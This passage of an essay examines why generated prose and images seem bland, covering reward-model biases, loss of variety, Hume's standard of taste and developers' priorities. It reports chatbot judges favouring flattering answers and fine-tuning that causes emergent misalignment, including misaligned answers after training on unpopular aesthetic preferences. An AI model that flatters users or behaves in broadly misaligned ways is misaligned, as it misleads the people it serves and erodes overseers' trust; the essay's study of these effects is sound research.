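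The 39.4% disagreement rate is weaker evidence against the reward models than it seems. Random choices would disagree with the vote half the time, and where people are evenly split, even a perfect model of the average person would often disagree with a panel of three. On flattery, for example, the reward models chose the flattering answer slightly less often than people did, but still disagreed with the vote on 41% of the pairs. Comparing how often reward models and people chose the rewritten answer is more informative. By that measure, the reward models clearly overrated jargon and vagueness, but their strong preference for lists matched people's. A more accurate reward model therefore wouldn't help someone who hates bullet points, whose preferences differ from most people's.

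Average disagreement fell to 32.5% after retraining on examples in which the altered answer lost. It fell by 23 percentage points for vagueness and 17 for jargon, but rose by about 4 for flattery and 5 for lists, which the reward models had not overrated before retraining. General performance hardly changed. This kind of error therefore looks fixable, at least once someone has identified the feature.

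In image generation, some reward models give higher scores to pictures that ignore the request. In *Position*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) took 300 photograph captions and had a language model add features that people usually rate poorly, such as blur, gloom or a chaotic layout. Image generators made one picture from each original and each altered caption, and the reward models scored both pictures against the altered caption. Another AI model, whose judgements agreed well with people's, found that the picture made from the altered caption was the better match in nearly every pair.

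HPSv3, a recent reward model, gave the higher score to the better match only 38% of the time, and its predecessor HPSv2.1 did so 57% of the time. CLIP, an older model that matches pictures to text and has no training on preferences, was right 91% of the time, so difficult captions can't explain the reward models' low accuracy. Guo and colleagues conclude that reward models in general do very poorly, but PickScore was right 85% of the time, as often as GPT-5. The problem seems to lie in particular reward models, though developers have used some of these to train generators.

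HPSv3 also gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* 5.2 points, while ordinary pictures from Google's Nano Banana averaged 12.1. Guo and colleagues don't consider this a malfunction, because HPSv3's developers built it to measure general appeal. Its scores could accurately reflect what most people find attractive and still be wrong for a user who asked for something else.

Faulty scores explain glossy pictures and padded answers fairly well, but they explain what seems wrong in generated fiction less well. In the blind comparison, general readers slightly preferred the machine's passages to those of trained writers. They should have disliked the machine's passages if the rewards used to train the big companies' models were a very poor measure of good prose.

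### What a single comparison leaves out

Even a reward model that predicted every labeller's choice between two stories couldn't tell a developer how much quality people would give up for variety. A developer could score a whole collection as

score = average quality + γ × variety

where γ is the exchange rate. The usual data contain no comparisons between collections, so they are equally compatible with a γ of 0 and a γ of 5. Training on the average score of single outputs in effect sets γ to zero.

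If this is where the gap lies, developers should be able to add variety without making individual outputs worse, as happened in some of the experiments with images. Labellers' choices between sets should also sometimes contradict their choices between single stories. For example, someone who prefers the lighthouse story in every pair might reject ten lighthouse stories in favour of ten assorted ones. Researchers could test this by asking people to choose between two sets of ten stories. They could then gradually make the stories in the varied set worse until people stopped choosing it, to estimate γ.

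The Olmo models' stories lost most of their variety during supervised fine-tuning, before any training on preference comparisons, so those comparisons can't explain most of the loss. But people who choose fine-tuning examples one at a time may also miss repetition across them, since each of fifty excellent answers would pass even if they all included the same bakery.

The explanation doesn't cover objections to a single passage. Trained readers who saw one machine passage and one human passage usually preferred the human one, even though they hadn't first read many others by the same model.

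### Whose taste

The case of those trained readers suggests that the gap could also lie between groups of people. Preference tuning can make nearly all of a model's output match what a slight majority prefers, so a minority with different taste may get almost nothing it likes.

Averaging can also favour a picture that is nobody's first choice. *The rise of opinionated models* (2025) describes one user who loves high-fashion photography and another who loves minimalist drawings. Training on both users' choices together suits neither. Suppose each user gives their favourite kind of picture 9 points and the other kind 3, while both give a pleasant, glossy picture 6.5. If they choose between pictures according to the Bradley–Terry model, the glossy picture beats either of the others in 52% of comparisons. If the reference model produces all three equally often, the glossy picture makes up 56%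 of the tuned model's output at β = 0.1 and 99.98% at β = 0.01. A model trained on just one user's choices would hardly ever produce the glossy picture.

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume argued in *Of the Standard of Taste* that some tastes are better than others. If so, a separate model for each taste isn't the obvious remedy. Hume accepted that some differences are blameless. A reader might love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and nobody should try to correct that. But other differences come from prejudice, poor sense, or a lack of delicacy, practice or comparison. Few people are free of all these defects, and Hume took the joint verdict of those few as the standard of taste.

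To explain delicacy, Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a large cask. One calls it good apart from a hint of leather, and the other detects iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong. The five readers who recognised generated articles also noticed something that others missed, and the articles' known origin proved them right. But recognising a machine's prose doesn't prove that the prose is bad, just as detecting leather doesn't prove that the wine is bad.

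In his remarks on practice, Hume describes a florid, superficial beauty that pleases at first but "soon palls upon the taste". If generated prose has this kind of beauty, general readers should enjoy it and practised readers should not, which is roughly what the blind comparison found. The trained readers also agreed with one another far more than the general readers did, as Hume would expect of better judges. They stopped preferring human prose once the machine's prose improved, so their earlier preference probably wasn't just prejudice against machines.

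An obvious objection is that good judges may simply be people with expensive educations. Katai's thesis on art critics considers whether their standard would only repeat the values of an elite, drawing on the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's book *Distinction*, which connects taste with social class. The trained readers' agreement could also reflect their shared schooling. Hume's criteria are hard to apply neutrally because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume’s Aesthetics* explains, someone still has to decide whether a critic's responses are delicate enough and whether the critic has made the right comparisons. Hume's safeguard was time, since Homer had pleased readers in Athens and Rome and still pleased them in Paris and London. This safeguard doesn't help with a language model that its developer will replace within a year.

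One part of Hume's claim can be tested without deciding who the good critics are. If florid prose becomes tiresome with exposure, general readers should like it less after twenty stories, even if nobody tells them what to think. If their ratings moved towards those that trained readers gave at the start, the trained readers would have predicted other people's later opinions, not just repeated the norms of their class. If the general readers' ratings did not change, the case for giving trained readers more weight would be weaker.

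A developer could also argue that a default should please most people. Guo and colleagues accept that a system may favour general taste by default, but insist that it must still follow an explicit request for something else. When the caption asked for an unconventional picture, Nano Banana's average HPSv3 score fell from 12.1 to 2.7, which here is a sign that it followed the request. The score of DanceFlux, a version of FLUX tuned partly on HPSv2.1, fell only from 13.9 to 12.8. About 64% of the time, the picture it made from the altered caption matched that caption no better than its ordinary picture did.

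### Who made it

Some readers object to a text only because no person wrote it. Walter Benjamin's 1930s essay on art and mechanical reproduction is the best-known source for this kind of concern. Benjamin argued that even a perfect copy of a painting lacks the original's aura, which comes from its unique existence in one place and its history. He thought it makes no sense to ask which print of a photograph is the authentic one. The argument needs some adjustment for a generated story, which isn't a copy of any original but seems to lack a person who meant it.

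Suppose a friend and a program write identical letters of condolence. A reward model whose only input is the text must give both letters the same score. If the friend's letter is worth more to the recipient, a score based on the text alone cannot be accurate for both.

Telling the reward model who wrote each letter wouldn't help. The model being trained writes every output, so a penalty for inauthenticity would lower every reward by the same amount. Subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change the optimum, because the constant cancels when the probabilities are normalised. The model would write the same letters however large the penalty was. Training can only change things that vary between outputs. For example, it could discourage a model from writing about the loss of its own mother, or encourage it to help users write their own letters.

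On this view, the gap should appear when readers know or suspect a text's origin and disappear when they don't. The label experiments fit the first prediction, since even prize-winning human stories got lower ratings when readers thought a machine had written them. But the second prediction fails for trained readers, who usually preferred human prose even when nothing was labeled. So origin is probably a separate concern that adds to the others.

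Hume wanted critics to consider only the work itself and to forget any friendship or quarrel with its author. That seems reasonable for a horror novel but absurd for a letter of condolence, whose purpose depends on who sent it. Hume did not always ignore facts outside the work, though. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that believing a thing to be rare greatly increases our pleasure in it. If so, learning that a model has written the same story for thousands of people could reasonably reduce a reader's pleasure in it, even if the reader doesn't care whether the author is human.

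Honest labelling would address part of the concern, because it prevents deception, which may be all that some people object to, and lets others avoid generated work. But a label wouldn't make the program's letter one from a friend. Labels are also too coarse to describe work that a person and a model made together. And if readers rate labelled work lower regardless of its quality, labelling penalises people who disclose that they used a model more than those who hide it.

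### What developers pay for

The gap might also reflect ordinary decisions about data and cost. *Why AI writing is mid*, from Interconnects, the newsletter of RLHF textbook author Nathan Lambert, argues that companies balance style against helpfulness, honesty and other goals, and that style tends to get lower priority because it is harder to measure. Companies also train models to avoid strong opinions, which the best writing has. The people who write training data are often paid per example, which gives them a reason not to spend long on each sentence. And most users want to absorb information quickly, which richer prose would often make harder.

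Lambert's main argument is that no company is remotely ready to sacrifice mathematics or coding for slightly better prose, because better writing brings in little money. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 wrote somewhat better than its contemporaries, but OpenAI withdrew it soon after launch because it was slow and expensive. Lambert adds that many of his colleagues found Olmo more useful in versions that scored lower on popular tests of chat quality. A developer that follows those scores may therefore be choosing a style its own staff don't like.

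If this is right, a developer who trains a model for a particular taste should get it. That seems to be happening with image models. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* describes an "opinionated" model, made with the company Krea to avoid oversaturated textures and produce more varied pictures. According to Guo and colleagues, Krea tuned it to the team's own taste instead of a general standard, and in their tests it followed unconventional requests better than any other version of FLUX. Black Forest Labs also reports that it matched a leading closed model in human preference tests, so its particular taste didn't make it unpopular. In *Krea 2 Technical Report*, Lee, Millon and colleagues name wide aesthetic diversity and creative control as the aims of Krea's next series. Black Forest Labs and Krea are describing their own products, but the results from Guo and colleagues are independent.

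For prose, the best evidence is that ordinary fine-tuning on as few as two books by one author changed a model's style. Lambert thinks a great writing model would need a new post-training process from start to finish, not just a light fine-tune. This finding and his view are compatible, because changing a model's style may be easier than teaching it to invent good plots.

A gap that fine-tuning can close is still evidence about learned objectives in general, although some people conclude otherwise. Easy repair shows that the model was capable of better writing, but its original default shows what training produces when nobody is paying attention to a quality. This matters for qualities that nobody has thought to check.

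### From taste to other values

The most ambitious claim about generated prose is that its bad taste is a warning about the model's values. Slightly wrong priorities about honesty or fairness are harder to see than bad taste, but if training gets taste wrong, it may have got these wrong too. This inference has some basis, because developers use RLHF to train both taste and values. Lambert writes that RLHF emerged for problems that are hard to specify, and honesty is also hard to specify.

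The taste gap is weaker evidence of a hidden fault in a model's values if models without the fault often show the gap too. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has such a fault. If models with the fault have bad taste 90% of the time and models without it 45% of the time, seeing bad taste raises the chance to 46%. But if companies neglect taste so thoroughly that the figures are 95% and 90%, it rises only to 31%. Lambert's account of the market suggests that the second case is closer to the truth.

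The inference would be stronger if models learned taste and morals together, and there is some evidence that they do. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that experts surveyed in advance failed to predict this effect, and that the general bad behaviour is a more stable and efficient solution for the model than the narrow one.

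In *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Woodruff got a similar result by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 to express unpopular aesthetic preferences, in areas such as music and architecture. The training data contained nothing harmful, but the model then gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time on questions from the original research. Training on popular preferences had a notably smaller effect, and a second model showed the same pattern.

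That does link taste to values, but in the opposite direction from the one this argument needs. The bad answers came with *unpopular* taste, while people usually complain that assistants' taste is too conventional. If anything, Woodruff's result suggests that bland taste goes with conventional good behaviour. The cause is also uncertain. One commenter suggested that the model had learned to play someone who enjoys provoking people, which would explain the tastes and the bad answers without any deeper connection. Another reported broad misalignment from a quite different kind of harmless but unpleasant data.

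Bharadwaj and colleagues provide a more direct check on whether errors about style predict errors about honesty, since flattery involves both. The four reward models overrated jargon but not flattery, so anyone who had predicted the second from the first would have been wrong. The three commercial chatbots that the researchers used as judges did overrate flattery, choosing the flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. This is worrying because developers often use such models in place of human judges. But the researchers found it by testing for flattery, and nobody could have inferred it from the results on jargon.

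Taste is also a poor guide to many other values, because it differs from them. Answers about whether two medicines are safe to take together don't need to be varied. People can disagree about Ovid without anyone being at fault, but not about whether a model should invent a source. Companies have put far more effort into honesty and safety than into prose. It also isn't clear that AI *should* match existing taste, since good art sometimes changes it. Helliwell (2024), in *Aesthetic Value and the AI Alignment Problem*, asks whether the alignment problem extends beyond moral values, and Guo and colleagues summarise her as arguing that we might not want AI to share human aesthetic values fully.

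A narrower and much safer inference is that if a score for single outputs can't measure variety, it can't measure any other property of a whole collection, whether or not that property has to do with taste. An assistant that gives each user a reasonable answer to a contested political question could still give millions of users the same answer. Each answer would be acceptable on its own, as each lighthouse story is. The Olmo models lost variety on contested questions, which suggests that the problem isn't only theoretical.

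The broader inference could also be tested, by changing a model's taste and as little else as possible. Researchers could start with the GPT-4o models that imitate particular authors, and give them and the original GPT-4o the same tests of flattery and honesty. If the models with better taste also scored better, bad prose might be a useful warning after all.
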